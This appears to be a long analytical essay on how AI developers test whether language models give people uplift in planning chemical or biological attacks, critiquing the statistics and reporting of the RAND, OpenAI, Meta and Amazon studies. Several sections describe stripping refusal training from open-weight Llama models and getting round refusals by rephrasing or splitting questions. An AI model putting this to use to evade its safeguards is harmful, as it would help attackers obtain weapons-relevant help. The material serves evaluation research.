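Cells using LLM A scored 0.88 points higher than the internet-only cells on the operations half of the score and 0.50 points lower on the biology half. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with four cells on each side, both could easily be chance. But if the differences were real, the combined figure of +0.12 would hide most of the model's effect. Meta's study had more stages and metrics to combine, which gave opposing effects more chances to cancel out.

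RAND's data also contain a real pair of plans like the invented ones above. The LLM A cell scored 3.00 for biology and 2.75 for operations in the first scenario, and the LLM A cell in the third scored 1.25 and 4.50. Both plans have an ordinary average of 2.875, but their viability scores were 2.87 and 2.37 because the second cell had built its operation on biology that the experts found confused or wrong. The formula mattered much less over all the cells, where ordinary averages would have put LLM A ahead by 0.19 instead of 0.12.

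RAND settled the scores with a non-anonymous form of its own Delphi method. The experts rated the plans separately and then met for two days. For each plan, the expert with the lowest score spoke first, followed by the one with the highest. The others then added anything new, and everyone submitted a final score. According to the report, the experts mostly agreed from the start and the discussion changed scores only modestly. However, the scores fell by more than half a point on average, which is more than twice the difference between the cells with and without a model. If the fall was similar in every condition, it did not affect the comparison.

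RAND added three extra cells to the third scenario, all with a chatbot. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans scored lowest and third-lowest of the fifteen. The third had a lot of experience with language models, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. This is one of the study's most striking results, but the cell finished late, so only four experts graded its plan, without the discussion. If its score had fallen by the same half point as the others, it would have been below the 5.11 of the LLM A cell in the second scenario.

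The makeup of a cell seems to have affected its score more than access to a chatbot did, as Mouton and colleagues observed. The twelve main plans scored between 1.98 and 5.11. Each scenario had only one internet-only cell, so a single unusual team could shift the baseline. One of these four cells spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario.

### When every plan fails

When a test is too hard for everyone who takes it, scores bunch together at the bottom of the scale and hide real differences between the test takers. Researchers call this a *floor effect*. Suppose that graders give a 1 to any plan with a fatal flaw. An internet-only team submits a plan with five such flaws, and a team with a model submits a plan with two. Both plans get a 1, so the measured uplift is zero, although the second team came much closer to a workable plan.

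RAND's results show at most a mild version of the problem. All the plans scored below satisfactory, but their scores spanned more than three points, so the scale could separate better plans from worse ones. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that the difficulty of the task may have left every plan deficient, which could help explain why they found no difference. They suggested dividing the two broad scores into finer ones to make later tests more sensitive. Meta's scheme did roughly that by using several metrics for each of four stages, so it should have recorded partial progress better.

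Estimates of the probability of success are especially prone to floor effects. Amazon counted an uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the scale, or ten percentage points for a probability. The technical experts put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6% on average for the biological plans written from scratch with the model. Even if they had put it at 0% for the plans written without the model, the difference would have been only 2.6 points. A rise from 0.5% to 2.6% would be a fivefold increase in the estimated chance of a catastrophe, but it would not count as material under this rule. Amazon's other metrics, such as the accuracy and completeness of each stage, left more room for improvement.

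How much a floor effect matters depends on what the study is for. If every plan is hopeless with or without the model, that is fairly good news about what people can do with it in the time allowed, because making a hopeless plan slightly less hopeless does not yet enable an attack. The same result is less reassuring to someone tracking how the danger grows, because the model may have removed several obstacles without changing the score. Walsh made the related point that RAND's plans may have failed for different reasons, and that comparing those reasons could help identify ways to prevent attacks.

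Meta did not say whether its experts thought any plan would work. Without the scores, its finding of no significant uplift is equally consistent with both groups writing competent plans and with nobody making any progress. A chart of the final scores for each condition would show which happened without disclosing anything about how to carry out an attack.

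## What "no significant uplift" can and cannot show

After the experts finalized their scores, Meta compared the two conditions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports one overall comparison and four narrower ones, by model and by type of weapon, and none showed a significant uplift. Meta's preliminary study had included a "robust power analysis" to calculate how many teams the main exercise would need.

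Meta published no other statistics, such as the number of teams, average scores, p-values or confidence intervals, and it did not say how large an uplift it designed the study to detect. The result could therefore mean that Llama 3 gave almost no help, or that it helped quite a lot but the study was too small to detect the effect.

### What a study of a given size can find

A high p-value means that the observed difference would be unsurprising if the model had no effect, but it might be just as unsurprising if the model had a moderate effect. To interpret a *null result* (a comparison with no significant difference), readers need to know the study's *statistical power*, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Power increases with the number of teams and the size of the effect, and decreases when scores vary widely for other reasons.

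Researchers usually aim for 80% power. The smallest true effect that gives them this chance is the *minimum detectable effect*. For a comparison of two averages at the usual 5% significance level, it is roughly:

d = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of teams in the two conditions, and d is the effect measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of teams fall within one standard deviation of the average.

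The 2.8 comes from adding two numbers. Even if a model does nothing, luck in which teams land in which condition will push the two averages apart, typically by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) standard deviations. Statisticians call this amount the standard error. A difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true effect were exactly that large, though, the observed difference would fall short about half the time. For an 80% chance of success, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, and 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8. (With very few teams, the requirement is slightly higher.)

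The table applies the formula to invented sample sizes. The third column expresses the minimum detectable effect as a ranking, and the last column gives the chance of detecting a smaller uplift of half a standard deviation.

| Invented comparison | Minimum detectable effect (standard deviations) | Share of control teams that an average LLM team would then beat | Chance of finding an uplift of 0.5 standard deviations |
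|---|---|---|---|
| 10 LLM teams, 10 control teams | 1.25 | 89% | 20% |
| 20 LLM teams, 20 control teams | 0.89 | 81% | 35% |
| 40 LLM teams, 40 control teams | 0.63 | 73% | 61% |
| 10 teams with the 405B model, 20 control teams | 1.08 | 86% | 25% |

A study with 20 two-person teams in each of two conditions needs 80 participants, which is a lot to recruit for a six-hour exercise about weapons. Even so, it would miss an uplift of half a standard deviation about two times in three. Detecting that uplift with 80% power would take 63 teams in each condition, or 252 people.

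The unit of analysis should be the team, because each pair wrote one plan. Counting individuals would raise the sample size from 20 to 40 per condition and make the minimum detectable effect look like 0.63 instead of 0.89. Extra graders can make each plan's score more reliable, which reduces the spread of scores, but they don't increase the number of plans.

RAND's study was much smaller than any of these examples. It compared eight cells that had a chatbot with four that did not. By the same formula, that comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 1.7 standard deviations or larger, so its high p-values are weak evidence against a moderate effect.

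### Why four more null results add little

Meta wrote that its result "holds true" in the subgroups, but this is weak confirmation. Each subgroup contains fewer teams than the whole study, so a null result there is likely even if the model helps. Suppose a study has 20 teams in each condition, half working on chemical scenarios and half on biological ones. The overall comparison has an 80% chance of finding an uplift of 0.89 standard deviations. If the model helps equally with both types of weapon, each half has only about a 50% chance of finding the same uplift.

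The comparisons also overlap, because Meta presumably compared both the 70B and the 405B teams with the same control teams. If those control teams happened to be unusually good, both models would look unhelpful. The five null results are therefore much weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

Testing the 405B model separately was still worthwhile, because averaging over both models could hide a large effect from the stronger one. For example, if 10 teams used each model, and the 405B model raised scores by one standard deviation while the 70B model did nothing, the average uplift would be half a standard deviation. Comparing all 20 LLM teams with 20 control teams would detect that only about 35% of the time, while a separate test of the 405B model would detect its effect about 73% of the time. Meta's null result for the 405B model is therefore some evidence against a very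 large uplift, but how strong that evidence is depends on the number of teams.

### What the power analysis is worth

Many uplift studies have been small, with little statistical analysis. Gupta and colleagues list several with ten or fewer participants per condition, some of which reported only descriptive results. Meta did consider how many teams it needed before running the main study, and a preliminary exercise is a sensible way to learn how much scores vary. If its calculation was sound, the study may have been large enough to detect an uplift that Meta's experts would have considered important.

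Meta wrote that the analysis ensured that the sample was "sufficient for statistical analysis", but readers can't check this without knowing the size of the effect that Meta wanted to detect. Any sample is large enough to detect some effect. Ten teams per condition, for example, are enough if the model adds 1.25 standard deviations.

It also matters how the target uplift was chosen. Researchers can decide what size of uplift would be worrying and recruit enough teams to detect it, or they can recruit enough teams to confirm the uplift observed in the preliminary study. The second approach is risky because a small preliminary study gives an unreliable estimate. If the preliminary study happens to show a large uplift, the main study will be too small to detect a moderate one.

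Meta was more open about its cyberattack study. Besides giving the number of volunteers, *CyberSecEval 3* warned that only large effects were detectable.

### How to support a claim of little or no uplift

A *confidence interval* would have made Meta's result much more informative. It gives a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true effect.

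Two hypothetical studies both find an uplift of 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The first has 10 teams per condition, and its 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to +2.1 points. The second has 100 teams per condition, and its interval runs from about −0.3 to +0.9. Both intervals include zero, so both studies could report "no significant uplift", but only the second gives good evidence that the uplift is less than one point.

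A developer can also use an *equivalence test* to check directly whether the uplift is small. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses the smallest uplift that would matter, called the margin. The test assumes that the true uplift is at least that large, and the developer can conclude that it is smaller only if the data are strong enough to reject this assumption. A full equivalence test also checks that the model does not make results worse by more than the margin. For a weapons study only the upper limit matters, because the concern is that the model could make attack plans better.

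With a margin of one point and the usual 5% error rate, a study passes the upper half of the test if the top of its 90% confidence interval is below one point. The larger invented study passes because its upper limit is about 0.8, while the smaller one fails because its upper limit is about 1.8.

Requiring an equivalence test changes the incentives for a developer that hopes to find no uplift. Having few teams and inconsistent graders makes a finding of "no significant uplift" more likely in an ordinary significance test, but it makes an equivalence test harder to pass. There is no sign that Meta kept its study small on purpose, but a rule for deciding whether to release a model should not give developers a reason to do so.

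Equivalence tests can require many teams if the margin is small. If a model truly has no effect, a study needs about 13 teams per condition for an 80% chance of ruling out an uplift of one standard deviation, and about 50 per condition to rule out half a standard deviation.

Choosing the margin is harder, because nobody knows how many points on an expert's scale correspond to a more dangerous attacker. An ordinary significance test does not avoid this problem. The number of teams still determines which uplifts the study will probably miss, and a developer that never sets a margin does not have to say whether those uplifts matter.

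### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

Six months before Meta released Llama 3.1, OpenAI published a null result with enough detail for outsiders to dispute it. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biology experts, who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of the experts and half of the students to use only the internet, and the rest to use GPT-4 as well, making four groups of 25.

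Participants worked alone, in supervised sessions of up to five hours. Each completed five research tasks, one for each stage in creating a biological threat, starting with the choice of approach and ending with release. The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and scoring guides. OpenAI measured accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and how difficult participants found the work. An expert graded the first three without knowing who had used the model, and a second expert confirmed the scores.

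| Average gain with GPT-4, on a ten-point scale | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness | +0.82 | +0.41 |

The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version, so the experts' larger gains don't show that expertise makes a model more useful. OpenAI also suspected that part of the gain in completeness came from the model's tendency to write long answers. OpenAI found no clear effect on innovation, time or difficulty.

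None of the differences was statistically significant, but OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy and that the research version might help experts find information. It also warned that the study could detect only very large effects, and planned to use the data in power calculations for later studies.

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, a level it treated as a reason for concern. More people reached this level with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the differences were not significant.

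### The dispute over the correction

OpenAI's result depended partly on how it handled the large number of tests. When there is no effect, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one. OpenAI used the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants make 50 possible tests, and correcting for all of them would lower the threshold from 5% to 0.1%.

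The correction prevents false alarms but makes the tests miss more real effects. OpenAI tested only for improvement, which makes slightly smaller effects detectable than the formula above gives. With 25 people per group, one such test has a minimum detectable effect of about 0.70 standard deviations. Correcting for 50 tests raises this to about 1.11.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of AI companies, argued that the correction was inappropriate because it is meant for "fishing expeditions", in which researchers try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one succeeds. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that a language model makes people more accurate, so in his view it should have combined the accuracy scores and run a single test. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its report that the difference in total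 accuracy would have been significant without the correction.

Marcus also objected that 25 people per group was a small sample, and that failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none. He pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it. If each task were a coin toss, that would happen once in 32 times. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of the 25 without it.

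His main criticism is persuasive. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model helped overall, and dozens of single-task tests, heavily corrected for multiple comparisons, were a poor way to find out. But it is also a problem to choose total accuracy as the decisive measure after seeing the results, because OpenAI had measured four other things and accuracy among experts showed the largest gain. A reasonable compromise would have been to correct for the handful of main comparisons instead of every task.

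The two supporting arguments are weaker. The same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to contain several strong biologists could easily lead on all of them. The probability of leading on all five by chance is therefore higher than one in 32. The split of four to one is also weak evidence, because if five of 50 people succeed and the model makes no difference, at least four of the five will be in the model group about 17% of the time.

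OpenAI had already conceded part of the argument in the original report, noting that common statistical methods aim to avoid false positives, whereas a false negative may do much more harm in a test of dangerous capabilities. It also got the same result with a different statistical test, but this did not answer the objection because it still used the corrected significance threshold. Walsh argued more generally that the same score differences in the OpenAI and RAND studies could have been significant if many more people had taken part.

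The same question arises for Meta, which made at least five comparisons and does not say whether it corrected for them. In a study with 20 teams per condition, a Bonferroni correction for five tests would raise the minimum detectable effect from 0.89 to about 1.08 standard deviations. Marcus could challenge OpenAI's conclusion because OpenAI published the gains and explained its tests, but nobody outside Meta can do the same for the Llama 3 result. If Llama 3 had raised scores by 0.88 points, as GPT-4 did among experts, Meta could have described the result in the same words.

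### Fixing the decision rule in advance

Amazon's Gupta and colleagues tried to reduce this freedom of interpretation with their Threshold Exceedance framework, published in July 2026. It requires researchers to define, before collecting data, who may take part, which attacks the study covers, and what result counts as uplift.

Amazon excluded people with no technical background because it thought they could not act on a model's instructions, and people with too much expertise because they might be dangerous without a model. Meta's low-skill teams had no formal training, which would put them below Amazon's minimum for chemical and biological scenarios, and some members of its moderate-skill teams may have been above the maximum. The two companies may therefore have measured uplift in mostly different populations.

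Researchers define a study's scope by specifying the stages of the attack and its intended scale. The scale affects how demanding a plan has to be. Amazon's chemical, biological and radiological scenarios all aimed at 100 or more casualties. Meta names four stages but gives no intended scale.

The decision rule requires at least one measure of plan quality to show a material uplift, meaning one that is significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least a tenth of the scale. This must hold both when people write a plan from scratch with the model and when they use it to revise an existing plan. Three further checks cover whether experts consider the model's instructions expert-level, whether the model gives practical technical instructions at all, and whether the plans would work reliably enough.

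For the reliability check, Amazon used its database of past plots to set a threshold. Of the 89 biological plots, 23 led to the use of an agent, so Amazon set the threshold for successful delivery at 26%. The technical experts gave the model-assisted biological plans an average 7% chance of successful delivery.

In the full study, 527 participants wrote plans, and only the radiological scenarios met the rule for material uplift. Amazon then added targeted safety training and filters, retested the model and found that it no longer exceeded the thresholds. Amazon's report is clearly better than Meta's in this respect because it states both the result and the action it led to.

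Amazon's study was also large enough to detect moderate effects. It compared biological plans written from scratch by 49 participants with the model and 90 without it. The minimum detectable effect, by the formula above, is about half a standard deviation before any correction for multiple tests.

Even so, the rule makes it hard to declare an uplift. If a study has 80% power in each of the two comparisons and they are independent, it has only a 64% chance of finding the effect in both. If the true improvement is exactly the required tenth of the scale, the observed improvement will fall short about half the time, however many people take part. The rule protects against raising an alarm over a trivial or accidental difference, but a result below its thresholds does not establish that the uplift is small. Establishing that would require a confidence interval or an equivalence test.

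### What developers should report

The framework covers how researchers run a study and reach a decision, while STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers what they publish afterwards. A report can satisfy each of STREAM's 28 criteria fully, partly or not at all. A report on bad tests can still meet the standard if it gives outsiders enough information to see that the tests were bad.

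Several criteria concern the strength of a conclusion. Developers should report a measure of uncertainty and state which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent. They should also say what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance. For open-weight models, they should predict how performance might improve over the following 12 to 24 months.

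These criteria are for benchmarks, which put set questions directly to a model. For uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues provisionally advise developers to be clear about what a study does and does not have enough statistical power to show, and not to overstate the results of small studies.

The table applies both of these later documents to Meta's text.

| What to specify or report | Source | What Meta's text provides |
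|---|---|---|
| Limits on participants' expertise | Gupta and colleagues | Two broad skill classes |
| Stages and scale of the attack | Gupta and colleagues | Four stages, no intended scale |
| Rule for deciding what counts as uplift | Gupta and colleagues | None |
| Uncertainty around the result | McCaslin and colleagues | None |
| What the study had power to show | McCaslin and colleagues | A power analysis, without the sample size or target effect |
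| Evidence that would have changed the conclusion | McCaslin and colleagues | None |
| Overall conclusion about risk | McCaslin and colleagues | "Low risk" from release |

Other developers also left out much of this. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. There were seven criteria that none of the reports met, including the one on evidence that would have changed the conclusion. Google DeepMind was the only one of the three companies to give confidence intervals for a virology test, but also the only one to leave out the human scores. Reed and colleagues examined only benchmarks, so their results do not show how well these companies reported uplift studies.

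In 2026, developers still had no settled way of reporting biological test results. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, described a working group on making these results comparable. NTI noted that even a model's reasoning-effort setting can change its score, and that developers do not always report the setting.

Secrecy could explain some of Meta's omissions, but probably not the most important ones. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists participant profiles, analysis methods, main findings and study limitations as safe for developers to publish. It reserves detailed analysis of results, which might include a full breakdown of scores by stage, for trusted networks. The number of teams and the minimum detectable effect seem to belong in the public category. When a detail is too sensitive to publish,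 McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement about it.

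## Which version of Llama 3 the teams used

Meta did not say in its technical paper or blog post whether the teams' version of Llama 3 would refuse dangerous requests. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a lack of improvement in the plans means the model had little to offer even when it answered every question, or mostly reflects its refusals.

### Four possible versions

A developer makes a chat model in two stages. Pre-training teaches the model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. Meta released both the pre-trained weights and a chat model, which it labels "Instruct", for each size of Llama 3.

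The teams could also have had a version that Meta never published, such as a *helpful-only model* or a *checkpoint*. Developers train a helpful-only model to answer requests without refusing, so that testers can measure what it can do. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

| Version | Response to dangerous requests | Available to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Released chat model | Usually refuses | Yes |
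| Pretrained model | No refusal training, but follows instructions poorly | Yes |
| Helpful-only model | Answers | No, but users can make something close to it |
| Earlier checkpoint | Depends on how far post-training had got | No |

The teams most likely used the released chat model or something close to it. Meta gave the teams' models web search and code execution, and of the releases listed in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, only the Instruct versions can use tools, so the pretrained model is unlikely. Meta also mixed its safety examples with its ordinary training examples instead of adding them at the end, so post-training would not have produced a helpful-only model as an intermediate step. Meta would have had to train one specially, and it would probably have mentioned doing so.

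The schedule also makes an earlier checkpoint plausible. The 405B was still in training in mid-April, which left Meta only about three months before its release to run the sessions and have the plans graded. An unfinished model would have been ready sooner and might have refused less than the released one, but it might also have been less capable. Meta's safety testers describe attacks that worked on "early checkpoints", so the company did test unfinished versions for other purposes.

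### A footnote about weapons prompts

Meta published one piece of indirect evidence about how the chat model handled questions about weapons. It compared how often the 405B model's answers broke Meta's safety policies with and without Llama Guard 3, a separate filter. When the filter screened both questions and answers, violations fell by 59% to 100% in twelve of thirteen categories of harm. In the thirteenth, "Indiscriminate Weapons", the change was 0%. *DIESEL* (2024), a paper on steering language models away from unwanted answers, reproduces Meta's definition of this category, which covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons.

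A footnote in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes the zero to the model's already low rate of violations, rather than to a failure of the filter. In this category, both violations and false refusals (refusals of harmless requests) were too rare for the test to measure. The unfiltered 405B chat model therefore almost never gave a forbidden answer about these weapons. If the teams had that model, it would probably have refused most blunt requests for help.

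This is decent evidence about the chat model, though Meta does not give the number of weapons prompts (the English benchmark had more than 4,000 prompts across all categories), and they may have been easy to recognise as dangerous. The low rate of false refusals suggests that a team asking about ordinary laboratory work, without mentioning a weapon, would usually have got an answer. But the footnote is about a separate test of a single model, so it does not show which version the teams used.

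### Why the version matters more for open weights

When a company keeps its weights private, testing the version that refuses shows roughly what customers will get, unless they find a way to trick the model. With open weights, users can cheaply remove the refusals, as Gopal and colleagues had shown with Llama 2, so a company that publishes the weights is also releasing the model without its refusals.

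A null result would be more informative with a helpful-only model than with the chat model. It would largely apply to the chat model too, since teaching a model to refuse should not make it more useful to an attacker. If only the chat model were tested and showed no uplift, the helpful-only version might still provide some.

Refusals could make a real uplift much harder to detect. If a model without refusals would raise scores by one standard deviation, a study with 20 teams in each condition would have about an 89% chance of finding that uplift. If the teams instead have a version that refuses 60% of their requests, and the benefit shrinks in proportion, the uplift falls to 0.4 standard deviations and the chance of finding it to about 24%. The proportional assumption is crude. The benefit could shrink less if teams rephrase refused questions or look up the answers elsewhere, or more if the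 model refuses the questions that matter most.

Users can also start from the pretrained weights, which never had refusal training. But turning a pretrained model into a good assistant takes work, and Meta used millions of human-written instructions and preference judgments to do it.

The 405B model's size is something of an obstacle. At its original precision, it does not fit in the memory of a machine with eight high-end Nvidia chips, so Meta ran it on two such machines. A compressed version needs only one, which people can rent. Only one person has to do the retraining, because they can publish the altered weights for novices to download.

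### What the critics knew and what they inferred

Three days after the release, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, objected that Meta had tested the wrong version. In *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024), the center credited Meta with testing voluntarily but wrote that, "as far as we can tell", Meta had tested only the version with the most safety training. It called this "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system".

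The Center for AI Policy was right that Meta's paper reports no weapons test on a model without its safeguards. The center also inferred that Meta never ran such a test, and worded this as an inference. The inference is reasonable given how Meta trained the models, but the paper does not confirm it.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation FAR.AI, were more cautious. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, they wrote that Meta had disclosed too little for readers to tell which kind of model it had tested. They call a model *pre-mitigation* if it has no safeguards and refuses nothing, and *post-mitigation* if its safeguards are in place. They want companies to test both. If the pre-mitigation model is dangerous, publishing its weights is clearly unsafe, however reliably the finished version refuses. A company that keeps the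 weights private might still be able to sell access to the same model safely.

Bowen and colleagues also discuss the opposing view that a company needs only one convincing argument for safety. On this view, a company that shows its model cannot do serious harm even without safeguards doesn't need to test the refusals. They reply that refusal tests also show whether the safeguards will be good enough for later, more capable models. That is a fair reason to run both tests, but the opposing view seems right about a single decision to release weights. Even so, it doesn't help Meta much, because only a test of a model that doesn't refuse could show that the model is safe without safeguards.

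Part of their criticism goes too far. They describe Meta's public disclosure as one vague statement and quote the blog post, but the technical paper has five paragraphs on the study. Those paragraphs don't identify which version of Llama 3 the teams used either, so the main complaint is still valid.

Other companies' practices varied. According to Bowen and colleagues, OpenAI reported detailed comparisons of both kinds of model for o1, one of its late-2024 models. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models but didn't say how often that version refused, and Google reported tests only of the finished Gemini 1.5. OpenAI had already given the biology experts in its GPT-4 study a version that answered directly, even though its customers could not download the weights and retrain them.

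Bowen and colleagues also noticed that *CyberSecEval 3* describes some models as running "without guardrails" even though they persistently refused requests. Perhaps Meta meant only that it had switched off separate filters such as Llama Guard. If so, even a statement that the weapons teams had used Llama 3 without guardrails would not have shown which version they used.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety practices, made a broader complaint. In 2024 he rated Meta as very poor at *elicitation*, which means bringing out a model's full ability through tools, prompts or training. His clearest example comes from an earlier round of Meta's cyberattack tests, in which models scored low and Meta concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt the field. Other researchers then let models reason step by step and use tools, and the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%.

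The example is strong evidence that Meta had underestimated what language models could do in cyberattacks. It applies less directly to the weapons study, because Meta did supply tools there. A point Stein-Perlman made in 2025 about a later Meta model is more relevant. Meta had left malicious retraining out of its tests because it assumed the attacker would not be an expert in language models. Stein-Perlman objected that anyone can retrain an open model and publish the result for others.

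### How much the refusals hide

In July 2025 the FAR.AI researchers published *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), which measured what several Llama 3 models would do with and without their safeguards. It combined two scores. The first was accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge relevant to weapons, where guessing would get about 25% right. The second was compliance, the share of openly dangerous questions that a model answered instead of refusing. An AI model wrote the 283 dangerous biology questions, and an automated grader judged the responses.

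The researchers multiplied accuracy by compliance to estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities". The *safety gap* is the difference in this score between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. The table gives the biology results for the safeguard-removal method used in their main chart. The 1B and 3B models are from Llama 3.2, and the others are from the slightly earlier Llama 3.1.

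| Model | Accuracy, as released | Compliance, as released | Compliance, safeguards removed | Combined score, as released | Combined score, safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 3B | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 70B | 83% | 39% | 81% | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 |

Removing the safeguards changed accuracy by no more than a percentage point. Meta's safety training had made the models refuse more often without reducing their knowledge. Another removal method raised compliance to 98% or more in the 8B and 70B models, but the team could not apply it successfully to the 405B model.

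As released, the 405B scored about the same as models a hundred times smaller. Without safeguards, it scored twice as high as the 1B. Someone who tested only the versions that refuse would have missed most of the increase in capability with size, and the 405B's size was the main new feature of the July release.

Dombrowski and colleagues concluded that the safety gap widens as models get larger, but the 70B is an exception. Its gap is 0.34, smaller than the 8B's 0.53, because it already answered so many dangerous questions as released. The researchers left it out of their charts, saying it overlapped with the later Llama 3.3 70B, which complied with only 18% of the biology questions before they removed its safeguards. The combined score without safeguards does rise steadily with size.

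The chemistry results followed a similar pattern. As released, the 70B model answered 41% of 312 dangerous questions and the 405B model answered 6%. With safeguards removed, they answered 79% and 86%.

None of this measures uplift. No people took part, and the researchers did not check whether the answers to the dangerous questions were correct. They acknowledge that the combined score will be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones.

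The earlier FAR.AI paper gives a small reason to take that possibility seriously. Bowen and colleagues put 39 dangerous chemistry questions to several Llama models before and after removing their refusals. The 70B's refusal rate fell from 46% to 8%, but its share of correct answers stayed at 15%, or about six questions. The 8B's refusal rate fell from 80% to 8%, and its share of correct answers fell from 18% to 15%. Only Llama 3.3 70B improved, from 15% to 23%. The researchers did not trust their automated grader much on this test and put more weight on the multiple-choice results. The scores are also noisy with so few questions, but they illustrate how a model can refuse less often without becoming more helpful.

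Retraining can also make a model somewhat worse. With the method used in the table, the 405B's score for answer quality on harmless trivia fell from 0.97 to 0.92, and the 70B's fell from 0.96 to 0.85. A retrained Llama 3 might therefore have helped Meta's teams slightly less than a helpful-only model that Meta had carefully trained itself.

### What can be said for Meta's test

The criticism of weak elicitation applies less to the weapons study than to Meta's other tests. Meta provided tools and preloaded papers, which was more than many testers did in 2024. Some of the tools may also have reduced refusals, since Meta's safety testers found that early checkpoints sometimes delivered through a tool what they would have refused in plain conversation. But tools mostly improve the answers of a model that is already willing to give them. Meta does not report training the models to be better at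 the task or more willing to do it, although it did use a helpful-only model in later work.

Another defence is that refusals matter only if the task provokes them. Stein-Perlman thinks that leaving the refusal training in place may do little damage to most of Meta's tests of dangerous capabilities, some of which deliberately use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. He was discussing a later Meta model, however, and his concession applies only partly to a study in which people planned an attack. Much of that work is innocuous, such as summarising a paper or drawing up a timetable, and a chat model would have done it, but the model might have refused to assess a whole attack plan.

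The compliance figures probably overstate how often real teams would have met a refusal. Dombrowski and colleagues filtered out every question that did not look unsafe, so their set contains only requests that a model should easily recognise as unsafe. A sensible participant would ask many questions that gave no hint of a weapon.

Meta also tested people working with a model. They had six hours, so after a refusal they could rephrase, split the question into parts or try another approach. Meta's safety testers found that longer conversations tended to produce more harmful answers. Automated tests that ask each question once don't capture this. How much it helped Meta's teams depends on their persistence and skill. A low-skill pair might have just gone back to a search engine, as some of RAND's participants did.

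If the teams used the released chat models, refusals are a less plausible explanation for the 70B result than for the 405B result. In FAR.AI's tests, the 70B answered around 40% of even the most blatant questions, and it had nearly as much of the relevant biology knowledge as the 405B. Its teams therefore probably got a fair amount of help from it, but they still did not write significantly better plans. The 405B refused almost all such questions, so its teams may have gotten less help despite using the more capable model. In that case, Meta learned least about the model it had promised to test before deciding whether to release it.

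## Whether a written plan tests what stops real attackers

Real attackers would have to obtain materials, work with them skilfully and work out why each failed attempt went wrong. The teams in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* only had to describe such work well enough to satisfy a panel of experts, and nobody in Meta's study handled a dangerous chemical or grew a microbe.

How much this matters depends on which steps stop most attackers. A *bottleneck* is a step that defeats most would-be attackers, however well they do on the other steps. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all determined groups can write a workable plan, but only one in a hundred of those groups can carry it out. The overall chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5%. A model that gave every group a workable plan would double this to 1%. A model that didn't improve the plans but enabled one in ten of the groups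 with a workable plan to carry it out would raise it to 5%. Experts who grade only the plans could detect the first improvement but not the second, larger one.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence, concluded that the chatbots of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with internet access. But it noted that nobody had yet modelled or measured in detail how better information and planning lead to harm. Meta lacked this evidence too when it used the scores given to written plans to judge the risk of attacks. In Amazon's later study, Gupta and colleagues asked for fuller plans than Meta did. They divided a chemical or biological attack into eight steps, including how attackers would protect themselves. This makes it harder for participants to skip a difficulty, but they still don't have to overcome it in practice.

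### How a planning test can mislead

A planning test can overstate a model's contribution because nothing in the plan has to work. A team can write that it will buy a piece of equipment without having to obtain it. If the model gives a plausible but wrong instruction, the team may copy it into the plan without noticing the error. In a laboratory, the same mistake could delay the team by days or end the attempt.

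The test can also understate how much the model would help a real attacker. Much practical help comes after a failure, when someone describes what happened, the model suggests possible causes, and the person tries again. Meta's teams spent six hours writing plans and had no failed experiments to ask about, so they had no reason to use Llama 3 for this kind of troubleshooting, even if it was good at it.

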